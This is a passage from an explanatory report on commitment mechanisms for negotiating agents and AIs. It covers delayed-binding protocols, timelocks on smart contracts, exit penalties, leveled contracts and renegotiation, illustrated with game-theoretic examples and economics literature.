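Bob's conditional decision is safe because he can drive on and get 10 if Alice withdraws, and he gets −20 instead of −100 if she doesn't. He could refuse to withdraw, hoping that Alice will be too scared to keep her commitment. But with these payoffs, she should keep it unless she thinks he is more than 27% likely to refuse. Sondej expects agents to settle on the convention that the first to commit drives on and the second gives way.

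In a simple game like Chicken, Bob could have avoided the crash by committing to drive on only if nobody had committed before him. That works because he knows in advance what a rival commitment would look like. In a more complicated situation, agents may need time to work out whether their commitments clash. In DiGiovanni's example, two AIs each demand 60% of a resource. If the tentative period were longer than the time they need to verify each other's demands, they would discover the clash while the AI that committed later could still withdraw.

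### Bargaining during the wait

Even without a crash, the outcome is poor because Alice and Bob chose their commitments in a couple of seconds. At 0:37, Bob thinks of a better deal in which both cars stop, he publicly declares Alice the braver driver, and he pays her 1 unit. Alice would get 11 instead of 10, and Bob would get −1 instead of −20. But under the first three rules, Alice would have to give up her commitment without knowing whether Bob would honour the deal.

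The fourth rule removes this obstacle. Bob publishes the deal as a new commitment that becomes binding at 1:37, and lets Alice's decision depend on it. Alice seals a decision to withdraw only if Bob goes through with the deal. Bob seals his decision to go through with the deal at 1:31 and reveals that decision at 1:39. The system then binds Bob to the deal and releases Alice, and both cars stop. Bob has no reason to back out, because Alice would drive on and he would get −20 again.

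Sondej's timeline leaves Bob's original commitment to drive on in place. He agreed to withdraw it only if Alice kept hers, and under the deal she doesn't. The new commitment therefore also has to cancel his old one.

Alice might also refuse Bob's offer and wait for a better one, since he gains from the deal as long as he pays less than 20. If they haggle until the last second, she may turn down an offer that Bob has no time to replace. Sondej suggests a cutoff for new offers, so that both sides know which offer is final. This makes them less likely to miss a deal by accident, but it helps Bob, because Alice gains nothing by refusing a final offer of 1.

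### What happens without each rule

The protocol is complicated because each part prevents another race to commit first. The first agent to become visibly bound wins, so agents will exploit any way to show early that they won't withdraw.

| Part removed | What agents would race to do |
|---|---|
| Fixed length of the tentative period | End their own period first |
| Sealed decisions | Announce first that they will keep their commitment |
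| Cancellation by anyone who learns the decision early | Prove their decision to the opponent first |

The last of these works because Alice can't prove what she has sealed without giving Bob the salt, which he could then use to cancel her commitment. But if Alice seals her decision immediately after publishing, Bob may still guess from the timing that she never considered withdrawing. Sondej would therefore make agents wait for part of the tentative period before sealing anything.

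Without the third rule, Alice could also make her decision depend on Bob's. Each would then want the other to promise to give way, which is another game of Chicken. If both promised to withdraw if the other didn't, the system couldn't tell which of them should. Alice's inability to react to Bob is therefore an advantage, which is why the fourth rule lets her refuse his offer. The fourth rule can also create loops in which two decisions depend on each other, so it needs further restrictions.

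The only race left is to publish first. In the example, being first is worth 30, the difference between 10 and −20. The protocol makes a hasty commitment less likely to end in disaster, but it still rewards haste. It may even encourage extreme demands, since an agent can publish one immediately and withdraw it without penalty if another agent turns out to have published earlier.

### Ways around the protocol

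The system can forbid early binding only for commitments that agents register with it. Suppose Bob publishes his commitment at 0:01, and Alice throws out a real steering wheel at 0:30. Bob's commitment doesn't bind him until 1:01, so Alice wins despite starting later. She gets 10 instead of −20, so committing outside the system would have to reduce her payoff by more than 30 to deter her.

A commenter on the post similarly objected that if Alice commits first, she should prefer a "real" commitment to a revocable one that Bob can talk her out of. A defender of the protocol replied that Bob has little power to do so, because Alice's decision becomes final while he can still withdraw. That is a good answer when both agents use the system, but not when one of them can commit elsewhere. Sondej conceded that committing elsewhere might be too easy, and that making one system dominant would require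 "a crazy amount of cooperation". The same commenter repeated the objection in response to Macé and colleagues, but allowed that revocation might be valuable when both players committed before either learned of the other's commitment, which is the case Boomerang is designed for.

Participants could agree to penalise outside commitments. This would be easier when the commitments are smart contracts than when agents stake their reputations, because it is clearer what counts as a violation. But when one participant punishes another, the punisher loses something too, so each would rather leave it to the others. Sondej thinks agents are more likely to accept the protocol early, before they know who would benefit from committing ruthlessly.

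An agent could also cheat through a proxy. Alice announces that she will keep her commitment, then pays a reliable third party to add the salt, seal the decision and send it in her name. If the proxy never reveals the salt, Bob can't cancel the commitment, and he has good reason to believe Alice's announcement. Sondej has no solution to this problem. Sealed hardware could make it worse, because the hardware could prove to Bob that the proxy's program always sends the decision Alice announced and keeps the salt secret.

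Reputation creates a different problem. Bob might refuse to give way even when he commits second, so that future opponents will fear him. A crash leaves him 80 worse off than swerving would, but he gains 30 each time someone who committed before him backs down. Three such victories would more than make up for one crash. Making all agents anonymous would prevent this, but it would also destroy useful reputations for honesty. Erasing only the identities of ruthless agents would not work, because a new identity would then suggest that its owner had been ruthless.

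### When changing course gets steadily more expensive

Under Boomerang, an agent can withdraw at no cost until it seals its decision, and soon afterwards it cannot withdraw at all. *A Theory of Endogenous Commitment* (Caruana and Einav, 2008) analyses a more gradual arrangement. Two players announce what they intend to do when a fixed deadline arrives. They can change their announcements as often as they like, but the cost of a change rises as the deadline approaches, until it exceeds anything a player could gain by changing. Each player receives the payoff from the players' final actions, minus whatever that player spent on changes.

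In one example, a company decides whether to enter a market, and the firm already there decides whether to fight. Time runs from 0 to 20, and changing plans at time *t* costs *t*.

| | Company enters | Company stays out |
|---|---|---|
| **Incumbent fights** | Incumbent: 2; company: −10 | Incumbent: 10; company: 0 |
| **Incumbent doesn't fight** | Incumbent: 5; company: 3 | Incumbent: 12; company: 0 |

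If the company and the incumbent could each move only once, the outcome would depend on who moved first. The company would enter if it moved first, and the incumbent would tolerate it, but if the incumbent moved first, it would choose to fight and the company would stay out.

With rising costs, the order no longer matters. A company that faces a fight gains 10 by leaving, so it will leave at any time before time 10. The incumbent knows this, so before time 5 it can respond to entry by switching to a fight, which drives the company out and raises the incumbent's payoff from 5 to 10 before costs. After time 5, entry would cost the company more than the 3 it would earn. The company therefore stays out from the start, and the incumbent gets 12 without preparing to fight.

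Caruana and Einav proved that almost every game with two players and two actions has a single equilibrium in which each player's plan is its best choice at every point. If the players can revise their announcements often enough, this equilibrium doesn't depend on who moves when. At most one player changes its announcement, and only once. Timing also doesn't affect the equilibrium when two players have more actions, but it can when there are three or more players.

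This would take away the advantage of committing quickly in Chicken. Suppose that a crash is worth −100 to Alice but only −80 to Bob, and the other payoffs stay the same. If both plan to drive on, Alice gains 80 by switching to a swerve and Bob gains 60. Once the penalty for changing plans rises above 60, Bob would lose by switching, but Alice would still gain until it reaches 80. She foresees this, so she announces from the start that she will swerve.

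The agent with less to gain from backing down wins, however fast the other is. That gives agents a reason to make crashes less harmful to themselves, or to increase their own penalty for changing course so that they get stuck sooner. The result does not hold when the players are exactly alike, as copies of the same AI could easily be, because both get stuck at the same moment and the order of moves matters again.

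Rising costs can also let one player exploit another. Consider a game in which A chooses up or down and B chooses left or right:

| | B chooses left | B chooses right |
|---|---|---|
| **A chooses up** | A: 13; B: 3 | A: 1; B: 10 |
| **A chooses down** | A: 0; B: 5 | A: 0; B: 0 |

Up is better for A whatever B does, but if A announced up, B would choose right and A would get only 1. A therefore announces down, intending to switch later, and B chooses left to avoid getting nothing. A waits until a change costs 7, which is all that B could gain by moving from left to right once A has chosen up. A then switches to up and gets 6 after paying the cost, instead of 1, while B gets 3.

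### Timelocks on smart contracts

Developers often write smart contracts so that certain people can replace the code later, for example to fix a bug. These upgrade rights weaken the contract as a commitment, because whoever holds them could change the terms. A timelock limits this power by requiring a delay between scheduling a change and carrying it out.

OpenZeppelin, a security firm that publishes standard smart contract code, divides control of a timelock into three roles. A proposer schedules a change with a delay no shorter than a set minimum. A canceller can stop the change while it is pending. After the delay, an executor can put the change into effect. Users who object can leave in the meantime or ask a canceller to stop the change. Proposers named when the timelock is set up automatically become cancellers too. Anyone who wants to shorten the minimum delay must also schedule that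 change and wait.

Boomerang delays the start of a commitment, whereas a timelock delays its end. If nobody can bypass a seven-day timelock, the existing terms always have at least seven days left to run. With a fixed end date, the protection shrinks as time passes. The earlier counterparty would lose 8 by yielding and 2 for each period it held out, so four periods' notice would be enough to make it yield, whenever it arrived.

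The drawback is that the agent has to keep its commitment throughout the notice period, even after discovering a mistake. In the earlier example, a commitment gained 1 per period until it went wrong and then lost 4 per period. An agent that gave four periods' notice as soon as the commitment went wrong would lose 6 on average, which is worse than a single four-period term. But if a mistake lost only 1 per period, the agent would gain 6 on average, about twice as much as with the best fixed term.

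A July 2024 dispute at Compound, a lending service governed by its token holders' votes, shows how people can use a delay. Haig reported in *Compound Agrees To Distribute 30% Of Reserves To COMP Stakers* that nearly 52% of votes backed Proposal 289, which would have moved about $24 million of Compound's tokens into a vault controlled by a large investor known as Humpy. Critics called it an attack on Compound's governance. Compound queues successful proposals in a timelock, so the money did not move immediately.

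The next day, Compound's head of business development offered a deal. If Humpy cancelled the proposal by midnight, Compound would introduce a scheme paying 30% of its current and future reserves to people who locked up its tokens. Otherwise it would go ahead with Proposal 290, which would use a group of trusted signers to take power away from the delegate behind the first proposal. Humpy cancelled. The delay prevented the transfer and left time for a bargain, much as Boomerang's fourth rule is meant to do. But Humpy also won a concession by withdrawing, which could encourage others to make harmful proposals to get paid for cancelling them.

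Many organisations that run on smart contracts have no waiting period, or timelock. *Unpacking How Decentralized Autonomous Organizations (DAOs) Work in Practice* (2023) examined ten and found that five had none. *Balancing Security and Liquidity* (2025) links attacks on Beanstalk and UPCX to missing delays. On some blockchains, an attacker can acquire voting tokens, vote and get rid of them within one block, so nobody has time to object.

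According to Halborn's *Explained* (2026), the security council of Drift, a trading platform, removed its timelock delay a few days before 1 April 2026, when attackers used transactions they had already got approved to take over the platform's administrative powers. The attackers made Drift accept a token as collateral at an artificial price of $1 and raised the withdrawal limits. They then took about $285 million in 31 withdrawals over 12 minutes. A timelock would have given the council a chance to notice and reverse the changes, but only if somebody was watching.

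A delay can also apply to payments instead of changes to the code. *SoK* (2024), a survey of attacks on these organisations, describes a proposal by Eyal and Sirer to hold outgoing payments for a period such as 24 hours, during which software would reverse any that broke a preset rule, such as a limit on how much money can leave in a given time. Such rules are hard to get right, so Eyal and Sirer also suggest letting a majority of the community reverse a payment. This would protect against some mistakes missed during a waiting period before the commitment, but a counterparty could no longer treat a payment as final as soon as the contract sent it.

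## Leaving a commitment by paying a penalty

An exit penalty is a payment that releases one party from a commitment without the other's consent. Withdrawal during a waiting period is free, but it is only possible until the commitment binds. A penalty can let an agent leave at any time while the commitment lasts, and nobody has to judge its reason for leaving. The agent leaves if doing so is worth more to it than the penalty, so a counterparty who knows the penalty also knows how much the agent would have to gain before it left.

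### How large the penalty should be

In a constructed example, a seller promises a service for 10 to a buyer who values it at 14. A third party then offers the seller 20 for the same service, and the seller has time for only one customer. If the seller keeps its promise, it gets 10 and the buyer gains 4. If it leaves the commitment and serves the third party, it gets 20 minus the penalty, and the buyer gets the penalty. Any penalty between 4 and 10 makes both better off than if the seller had kept its promise.

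| Penalty | What the seller does | Seller gets | Buyer gains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Leaves | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| 4 | Leaves | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| 7 | Leaves | 13 | 7 | 20 |
| 12 | Performs | 10 | 4 | 14 |

If the penalty is below 4, the buyer would rather have had the service, and the seller may leave even when the buyer loses more than the seller gains. With a penalty of 2, for example, the seller would gain 1 by leaving for an offer of 13, while the buyer would lose 2. If the penalty is above 10, the seller turns down the offer of 20, and the two miss out on a combined gain of 6 unless they renegotiate.

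The upper limit depends on the offer. If the third party had offered 16, a penalty of 7 would have kept the seller in the contract, even though leaving would have raised the total by 2. A penalty of 4 gives the right result for every offer because it equals the buyer's loss, so the seller leaves only for offers above 14.

A higher penalty also gives the buyer a reason to want the seller to leave. With a penalty of 7, the buyer gains 3 more from the penalty than from the service, so it might get a friend to offer the seller 20 and disappear once the seller has paid. The seller can protect itself by making sure the new offer is binding before leaving.

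A penalty deters an agent from leaving only if it exceeds what the agent would gain by leaving, whatever its reason. The buyer who had read the secret formula would save 60 by refusing to pay for it, so a penalty of 50 would not hold that buyer to the promise. It would in effect cut the price from 60 to 50.

### Contracts designed for software agents

Negotiation systems for self-interested software agents used to make every contract fully binding. A contract could list exceptions, but the agents might not foresee every event, the list could become enormous, and an agent could lie about an event that only it had observed. Sandholm and Lesser (2001), in *Leveled Commitment Contracts and Strategic Breach*, proposed instead that each party be able to leave by paying a penalty. The size of the penalties sets the level of commitment.

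In the sequential version, the agents make their choices in this order:

1. The buyer and seller agree on a task, a price and a penalty for each of them.
2. Each privately learns its best outside offer.
3. The seller decides whether to leave.
4. If the seller stays, the buyer decides whether to leave.
5. If either leaves, it pays the other its penalty and both are free. Otherwise they carry out the contract.

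Sandholm and Lesser give an example in which the buyer's best outside price is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and the seller's best outside offer anything from 0 to 110. By waiting, the buyer expects to pay 50 and the seller expects to earn 55, so no fully binding price suits both. They can still agree on a price of 52.5 if the buyer can leave by paying a penalty of 30 and the seller by paying 20.

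The buyer decides last, so its choice is simple. It leaves if its outside price plus 30 is less than 52.5, which happens 22.5% of the time. The seller might seem to have an equally simple rule, which is to leave for any offer above 72.5. But if it stays and the buyer leaves, the seller is free to take its outside offer and also collects 30. If p is the chance that the buyer will leave, the seller should leave only if its offer exceeds

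price + (seller's penalty + p × buyer's penalty)/(1 − p).

Here that comes to about 87. A seller with an offer of 80 would get 60 by leaving but averages about 65 by staying, so it stays. More than three-quarters of the time the buyer stays too, and the seller ends up with 52.5 instead of 60. The buyer would often have been better off too if the seller had left and paid the 20. The seller can therefore stay in a contract that both would be better off ending, in the hope that the buyer will leave and pay. If they have to decide at the same time, both have this reason to stay.

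Even with this reluctance, the contract lowers the buyer's average cost from 50 to about 45.8 and raises the seller's average income from 55 to about 61.7. Both gain because the contract lets each of them take an unusually good outside offer.

Sandholm and Lesser proved that if outside offers have limits, the best leveled contract is never worse than the best fully binding one, because penalties can be set high enough that nobody ever leaves. They also proved that the best leveled contract is better for both parties than the best binding one if there is some chance that the buyer's outside price will be below the seller's average outside offer, or that the seller's outside offer will be above the buyer's average outside price. To prove this second result, they raise the contract price slightly and set the buyer's penalty so that the seller loses nothing on average when the buyer leaves. The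 penalty of 4 in the constructed example follows the same principle.

The advantage can disappear if the seller gives up a good offer to sign the contract and has little to fall back on. A seller can also misjudge how likely the buyer is to leave. In another of Sandholm and Lesser's examples, a seller turns down a sure 55 for a contract at 60 that the buyer can leave for 10. The seller expects the buyer to stay because it thinks the buyer's outside price will be between 50 and 150. The price is actually between 0 and 100, so the buyer leaves half the time. On average, the seller gets 35 because it has nothing to fall back on, and the buyer saves only 2.5.

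Leveled contracts suit agents that must commit before they finish their calculations. An agent can bid using a rough estimate, calculate more carefully if it wins, and pay to leave if the estimate was wrong. Low penalties can also cause chains of departures, or loops in which agents repeatedly leave and rejoin, so Sandholm and Lesser suggest penalties that rise over time. When no trusted third party collects the agents' decisions about whether to leave, each agent has an incentive to reveal its decision last. Sandholm and Lesser propose that agents exchange encrypted decisions before sending the keys, which is similar to the sealed decisions in Boomerang. Mitsubishi used leveled contracts in an electronic market for recycling construction waste in Japan.

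### Backing down from a threat or a demand

When an agent breaks a promise, paying the penalty to the counterparty makes up for some of the harm. But a penalty for abandoning a threat should go to somebody else, because paying the counterparty would reward it for refusing to yield.

Even then, a penalty may not separate good reasons for leaving from bad ones. In the earlier game of Chicken, Alice gets −1 if she yields to an opponent who holds firm and −10 if they crash. If the penalty for yielding is less than 9, she will yield, and any opponent who knows this can hold firm. If it is more than 9, she will crash even into an opponent who could never have yielded. She can't tell whether the opponent is stubborn or bluffing, so no penalty can let her yield in one case and keep her to her commitment in the other.

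When people are dividing something, a penalty can have a more gradual effect. *Commitment Tactics* (2009) quotes Schelling's example of union officials who plan to insist on $2, expect management to offer $1.60, and stir up their members before the talks. Officials who then accept less than $2 face angry members. In *A bargaining model based on the commitment tactic*, Muthoo (1996) proved that, under certain assumptions, a bargainer's share rises with its own marginal cost of revoking a demand.

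A simpler model in *Essays on the Impact of Commitment on Bargaining and Efficiency* (Dutta, 2012) makes the reason easier to see. Two players each demand part of $100. If the demands add up to more than $100, each player can stick to its demand or accept what the other's demand leaves. If both stick, neither gets anything. A player who backs down loses a known amount for every dollar it concedes.

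Let that amount be $1 for both players, and suppose A demands $80. B could accept $20, but it does better to demand $55. Retreating would then cost B $35 and bring in only $20, so B will stick to its demand. Retreating would cost A $35 but bring in $45, so A retreats. A's demand was so high that it left too little for B to gain by retreating.

If A had demanded $60, B could not have done this. To make its own retreat worse than getting nothing, B would have to demand more than $80, and A would then refuse to retreat as well, so B is better off accepting $40. The table shows the range of shares A can get in equilibrium for different costs of retreat.

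| A loses per dollar conceded | B loses per dollar conceded | A's share |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | $1 | 33–67% |
| $3 | $1 | 60–80% |
| $10 | $10 | 48–52% |
| $30 | $10 | 73–76% |

A's share rises with A's penalty for retreating and falls with B's. When both penalties are very high, the players divide the money roughly in proportion to their penalties. In equilibrium they agree at once and nobody pays a penalty, so raising one's own penalty seems to have no downside. Both players therefore have a reason to raise their penalties, which is another form of commitment race.

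A high penalty for backing down is dangerous when somebody makes a mistake. Suppose two players are dividing $100 and both demand $55. If the penalty is $1 for each dollar conceded, either player can give up $10 and still keep $35 after paying it. If the penalty is $10 per dollar, the same concession would cost $100, so neither backs down and they lose the whole $100.

Deadlock can also happen without a mistake if each player learns only its own penalty for retreating, and only after the demands are public, as in Crawford's model. Dutta examines a version in which the penalty is either zero or greater than the value of the whole prize. Disagreement is then always possible in equilibrium, and it is unavoidable if each player's chance of a high penalty is below one half and independent of the other's. A more modest demand may not help the other player retreat, because a player with the high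 penalty cannot retreat on any terms.

The result changes if costs can be anywhere from zero to more than the whole prize and both players learn these costs almost exactly before deciding whether to retreat. When both face the same cost, Dutta finds no equilibrium with disagreement. If the demands clash and one player retreats, it is the one who demanded more, so each wants to make the smaller demand. If their costs are independent, disagreement is also impossible when high costs are likely enough.

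In Dutta's real-world example, the Indian campaigner Anna Hazare and the government made incompatible demands over an anti-corruption bill before anyone knew whom the public would support. Hazare then won huge public support, so retreating would have damaged him. Everyone could see this, and the government backed down. A designer who uses penalties in bargaining should therefore make them public before anyone makes a demand, and keep them small enough that a player can still retreat after a modest mistake.

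### When only the agent knows whether leaving is justified

An agent may be the only one who knows whether it has a good reason to leave a commitment, and it may be tempted to leave without one. *Commitment vs. Flexibility* (Amador, Werning and Angeletos, 2006) studies this problem with a model of a person who divides a sum of money between spending now, c, and saving for later, k.

The person first chooses which combinations of spending c and saving k to allow. They then learn how urgent their present needs are, measured by θ, which nobody else can observe. When setting the limits, they want to maximise θU(c) + W(k), where U and W are the values of spending and saving. When they later pick a combination, they maximise θU(c) + βW(k) instead, where β is at most 1 and a lower β means stronger temptation.

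A tempted person with a need of θ makes the same choices as an untempted person with a need of θ/β. If β is 0.8, a tempted person with a need of 1 acts as if it were 1.25. If no need can be greater than 1.5, a tempted person with a need above 1.2 will want to spend more than any real need could justify. The best scheme therefore gives the same amount to everyone whose need is above a certain level, and that level is below 1.2.

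A minimum-savings rule does this by letting people choose freely as long as they save a set amount. Let F(θ) be the chance that a person's need is no greater than θ, and f(θ) the density of needs at that level. Amador and colleagues proved that the rule is optimal if and only if

F(θ) + (1 − β)θf(θ)

never falls as θ rises towards the level at which the minimum takes effect. Greater needs can be rarer than smaller ones, but they must not become rare too suddenly. For a smooth distribution with β at 0.8, a need that is 1% greater can be at most about 6% less common.

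To illustrate the rule, suppose needs are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0.5 and 1.5, and U and W are logarithms. These assumptions satisfy the condition.

| β | Minimum savings | People held at the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 42% | 27% |
| 0.8 | 44% | 50% |
| 0.6 | 48% | 86% |

The minimum should be higher when temptation is stronger. The minimum makes a person with the greatest possible need save more than the 40% they should, but a scheme that let them save only 40% would also let people with smaller needs save too little.

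When the condition holds, a penalty that destroys money cannot improve on the rule, under which people can use their judgement up to the limit and cannot pay to go beyond it. When the condition fails, a penalty can help. For example, if there are three levels of need and the middle one is very rare, a penalty on the option meant for that level can stop people at the other levels from choosing it, and few people ever have to pay.

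In *Commitment-Flexibility Trade-Off and Withdrawal Penalties*, Ambrus and Egorov (2012) see a larger role for penalties. They argue that Amador and colleagues implicitly assumed that people withdraw some money in every period, whatever their needs. Without that assumption, the best contract can include withdrawal penalties for people with the greatest needs.

Penalties also look better when somebody receives the money. *Optimal Illiquidity* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2025) models a government that shares the penalties it collects equally among all households. If everyone gives future money the same fraction, β, of its proper weight, the best early-withdrawal penalty is about 1 − β. When β is 0.8, a 20% penalty leaves a person 80 cents of each dollar withdrawn, which cancels out the temptation to withdraw early. If people differ in β, a system with two accounts, one of them completely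 liquid, comes close to the best result.

Another option is to check the agent's reason for leaving. Halac and Yared's *Commitment vs Flexibility with Costly Verification* considers a biased agent whose information an audit can verify. If audits are cheap enough, the best scheme lets the agent act freely up to a threshold. If the threshold constrains the agent enough, the agent can request an audit and then take whatever action the facts justify, even beyond the threshold.

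An AI agent's commitment could follow the same pattern. A supplier's agent might be free to deliver anything from 80 to 100 units. It could not pay a penalty to deliver fewer than 80, but it could request an audit after a factory fire. However, the savings model is about protecting an agent from its own temptations and has no counterparty. A counterparty who needs all 100 units may want a stricter minimum.

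### Agents with little to lose

A penalty deters an agent only up to the amount the agent can lose. If the seller in the constructed example has agreed to a penalty of 7 but owns only 2, it will leave for any offer above 12. Accepting an offer of 13 would reduce the total from 14 to 13, and the buyer would get 2 instead of 4. An agent that owns nothing can leave for free, and a penalty for retreating gives it no bargaining power because it could never pay.

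A smart contract can secure the penalty by holding it as a deposit from the start. But ten contracts, each with a penalty of 7, would tie up 70, and an agent without money would have to borrow the deposit. The counterparty also needs to know that nobody will reimburse the agent. If the agent's owner has secretly promised to cover the penalty, the agent has no reason to avoid it, and the owner may be willing to pay more than the counterparty expects.

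Copies make it harder to tell how much money backs a promise. Suppose that 100 copies of the seller each make one contract, all backed by the same fund of 70, which is enough to pay ten penalties. Copies that reason alike may all decide to leave on the same day, and then 90 of the buyers would get nothing. A penalty also has no effect if one copy pays it to another copy with the same owner.

An agent that can easily replace its identity can leave a contract and register under a new name. It then escapes any penalty that would affect its future dealings, such as a bad reputation or exclusion from a market. A deposit still works because the agent loses it whatever name it uses next.

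*How to Count AIs* (2026) argues that the law needs two kinds of identification for AI agents, one that connects every action to a human who can be held responsible and one that distinguishes the agents from each other. It proposes an "Algorithmic Corporation", or A-corp, a legal entity run by AIs that could own property, make contracts and go to court in its own name. The A-corp would own the computing power and other resources its AIs need, which would give them a reason to avoid liability and to share control only with AIs that had the same goals, since others might misuse those resources.

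This would provide assets from which to collect an exit penalty, however often the A-corp copied or replaced the software that ran it. But an A-corp without assets would be no easier to penalize than an agent that owned nothing. A counterparty would still have to check what the A-corp owned and how much of it was already pledged to others, or ask for a deposit.

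## Changing a contract when all parties agree

Unlike a paid exit, which one party can take without asking the others, renegotiation needs everyone's consent, so nobody has to accept a change that would leave them worse off. It can still hurt the parties who use it, because people act partly on what they expect to happen to the contract. If they expect everyone to agree to a change later, they may no longer have a reason to do what the contract was meant to encourage.

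*Contract Renegotiation in Models of Asymmetric Information* (Dewatripont and Maskin, 1990) gives the example of a teacher who announces a test for Tuesday so that her pupils will study on Monday. By Tuesday the pupils have studied, and everyone would be happy to cancel the test. But if the pupils expect it to be cancelled, they won't study on Monday.

The parties cannot easily promise not to change a contract, because if they all want to change it, none of them will object. Courts have also refused to enforce such promises. Attar, Bozzoli and Strausz (2026), in *Self-Revealing Renegotiation*, cite a 1919 New York case in which Judge Cardozo struck down a clause against later changes, reasoning that "the clause which forbids a change, may be changed like any other".

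### Paying for effort that nobody can see

Suppose an employer hires a worker for a project that has an even chance of success if the worker makes an effort. The employer can see whether the project succeeds but not whether the worker tried, so the contract pays 100 for success and nothing for failure. The worker dislikes risk and values any payment at its square root. After making an effort, the worker values the contract at ½ × √100 + ½ × √0 = 5. The contract costs the employer 50 on average.

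Once the worker has made the effort, but before anyone knows the result, both sides have reason to change the contract. A sure payment of 25 is also worth √25 = 5 to the worker, and it saves the employer 25 on average. With a sure 26, both would be better off. But a worker who expects this offer makes no effort, because the pay is the same either way.

*Moral Hazard and Renegotiation in Agency Contracts* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1990) showed that the employer cannot make the worker try every time. If the employer were certain that the worker had tried, it would offer full insurance, and a worker who expected that offer would have no reason to try. In equilibrium the worker tries only some of the time, which leaves the employer too unsure to offer full insurance.

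Suppose, for example, that the project succeeds a quarter of the time without effort, and that making the effort reduces the value the worker gets by 2.5, in the same units as the square roots. A worker who hasn't tried values the risky contract at ¼ × 10 = 2.5, the same as a sure payment of 6.25. After the time for effort has passed, the employer lets the worker choose between a sure 6.25 and the original risky pay. A worker who hasn't tried takes the sure payment, and one who has tried takes the risky pay. Both end up with 2.5 after subtracting any effort, so the worker is equally willing to try or not.

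The employer might still want to reduce the risk a little. It could lower the pay for success to 81 and raise the pay for failure to 1. Someone who had tried would still value this new risky pay at 5, but the employer would have to raise the sure payment to 9 to stop someone who hadn't tried from choosing the risky pay.

| | Average cost if the worker tried | Cost if the worker didn't try |
|---|---|---|
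| **Original terms** | 50 | 6.25 |
| **Revised terms** | 41 | 9 |

If the worker tries half the time, the revision saves the employer money. If the worker tries one time in five, it saves 1.80 on average but costs 2.20. In the 1988 working version of the paper, Fudenberg and Tirole give a formula for the highest chance of effort, x, at which no revision pays:

x/(1 − x) = m(n)(p − q) / [(m(s) − m(f))p(1 − p)].

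Here p and q are the chances of success with and without effort. The worker values the pay for success at s, the pay for failure at f and the sure payment at n. When the worker values a payment at u, m(u) is the extra money the employer must add per unit of increase in that valuation. If the worker values a payment at its square root, m(u) = 2u. The right-hand side is then (5 × ¼) / (20 × ¼) = ¼, so x = 1/5.

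If a success is worth 400 to the employer, its average profits are as follows.

| | Chance of effort | Employer's average profit |
|---|---|---|
| **Nobody can change the contract** | 100% | 150 |
| **The parties can renegotiate** | 20% | 105 |
| **The worker never tries** | 0% | 93.75 |

Only a fifth of the gain from effort remains. The worker is no better off either, getting 2.5 in all three cases.

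More generous pay can help sustain effort, because some workers become less eager for insurance as they get richer. If the employer paid 121 for success and 1 for failure, with a sure payment of 12.25 as the alternative, it could sustain a 26% chance that the worker makes an effort. In this example, the extra pay is worthwhile only if a success is worth more than 550 to the employer.

Fudenberg and Tirole thought their model might explain why companies let executives choose how risky their pay is, and why executives' pay often doesn't depend on how the company does after their retirement, though they described the evidence as a casual impression. In 1980, 83 of the 100 largest American corporations had stock option plans, which leave executives some choice about when to cash in, and only 14 had plans that restricted the sale of shares.

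The result also depends on who proposes the change. *Moral Hazard and Renegotiation* (Wickelgren, 2003) reports that later papers by Ma and by Matthews found that the full-effort contract can survive if the worker makes the offer. A worker who asks for a sure payment may look like one who hasn't tried, so the employer has a reason to refuse. But Ma's model has other equilibria, so giving the worker the right to propose does not guarantee effort.

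### Making the new offer backfire

Attar and colleagues show how to recover the full value of commitment in Fudenberg and Tirole's model. Their contract lets the worker respond to a new offer by privately asking for a coin toss, which makes the original contract either more or less generous. The worker sees the result before deciding whether to accept the offer, but the employer doesn't.

This example needs higher pay than the previous one, so that there is room to reduce it. Suppose the original contract pays 196 for success and 16 for failure. A worker who has already made the effort would accept a guaranteed 81 instead, which would again save the employer 25 on average.

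| | Pay for success | Pay for failure | Equally good sure payment | Average cost to employer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No toss** | 196 | 16 | 81 | 106 |
| **Heads** | 100 | 0 | 25 | 50 |
| **Tails** | 324 | 64 | 169 | 194 |

If the employer offers 81, the worker asks for a toss, accepts the 81 after heads, and after tails refuses and keeps a contract that costs the employer 194. The offer therefore costs 137.50 on average, compared with 106 with no offer. Even an offer just above 25, which the worker would accept only after heads, costs about 109.50 on average. The employer therefore does best to make no offer, and a worker who expects none has as much reason to try as if nobody could change the contract.

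The employer must not find out whether the worker asked for a toss, because it could then make a better offer to a worker who hadn't. But a court has to know this to enforce the right payment. In the smart-contract version, the worker hides the request behind a hash and reveals it only when the original contract pays out.

However, a hash doesn't prevent the worker from revealing the request early. The employer could offer 82 to a worker who proves they did not ask for a toss. The worker would accept, since 82 is better than the original contract and a toss is no better on average. A practical version would need to make such proof impossible or deter workers from giving it. Boomerang does this by letting anyone who learns a sealed decision early cancel the commitment.

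### Writing the later deal into the first contract

Economists usually study these problems by considering only renegotiation-proof contracts, which the parties will never jointly want to replace. According to the renegotiation-proofness principle, the parties can use such a contract to achieve anything they could achieve with one they later replace.

Fudenberg and Tirole argue for it as follows. Suppose the employer expects to replace contract A with contract B. It could offer B from the start. Both sides would then keep B, because if they would later prefer some contract C, the employer would have replaced A with C instead.

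The argument assumes that the parties can foresee the later deal and write it down, including how it depends on anything they learn in the meantime. They must also know how the later bargaining will work. Fudenberg and Tirole note that their version relies heavily on the employer making the offers. Dewatripont and Maskin point out that when these conditions hold, the freedom to renegotiate can never help the parties, since they could have put its result in the original contract.

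A designer can use the principle to test a contract by checking whether, at each later stage, all the parties would then prefer a different one. If they would, the designer should judge the original contract by the deal they are likely to end up with. The principle does not imply that renegotiation is harmless or that real parties will never do it. The employer in Fudenberg and Tirole's model, for example, could get the same result by offering only the risky contract and later replacing it with a choice that includes safer pay.

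A contract often fails this test because it reveals information. *Renegotiation and Information Revelation Over Time* (Dewatripont, 1989) analyses this problem. Dewatripont and Maskin describe a firm that insures itself against low profits. The insurer can see how many people the firm employs but not its profits. To stop a profitable firm from claiming, the contract makes a claimant cut more jobs than it otherwise would in each of two periods. After the first cuts, the insurer knows that the firm is in trouble, and both would gain by cancelling the extra cuts in the second period. But a profitable firm that expects this has more reason to make a false claim. The best contract may therefore have a profitable firm sometimes make the same first cuts as a struggling one, so that the cuts are weaker evidence of low profits.

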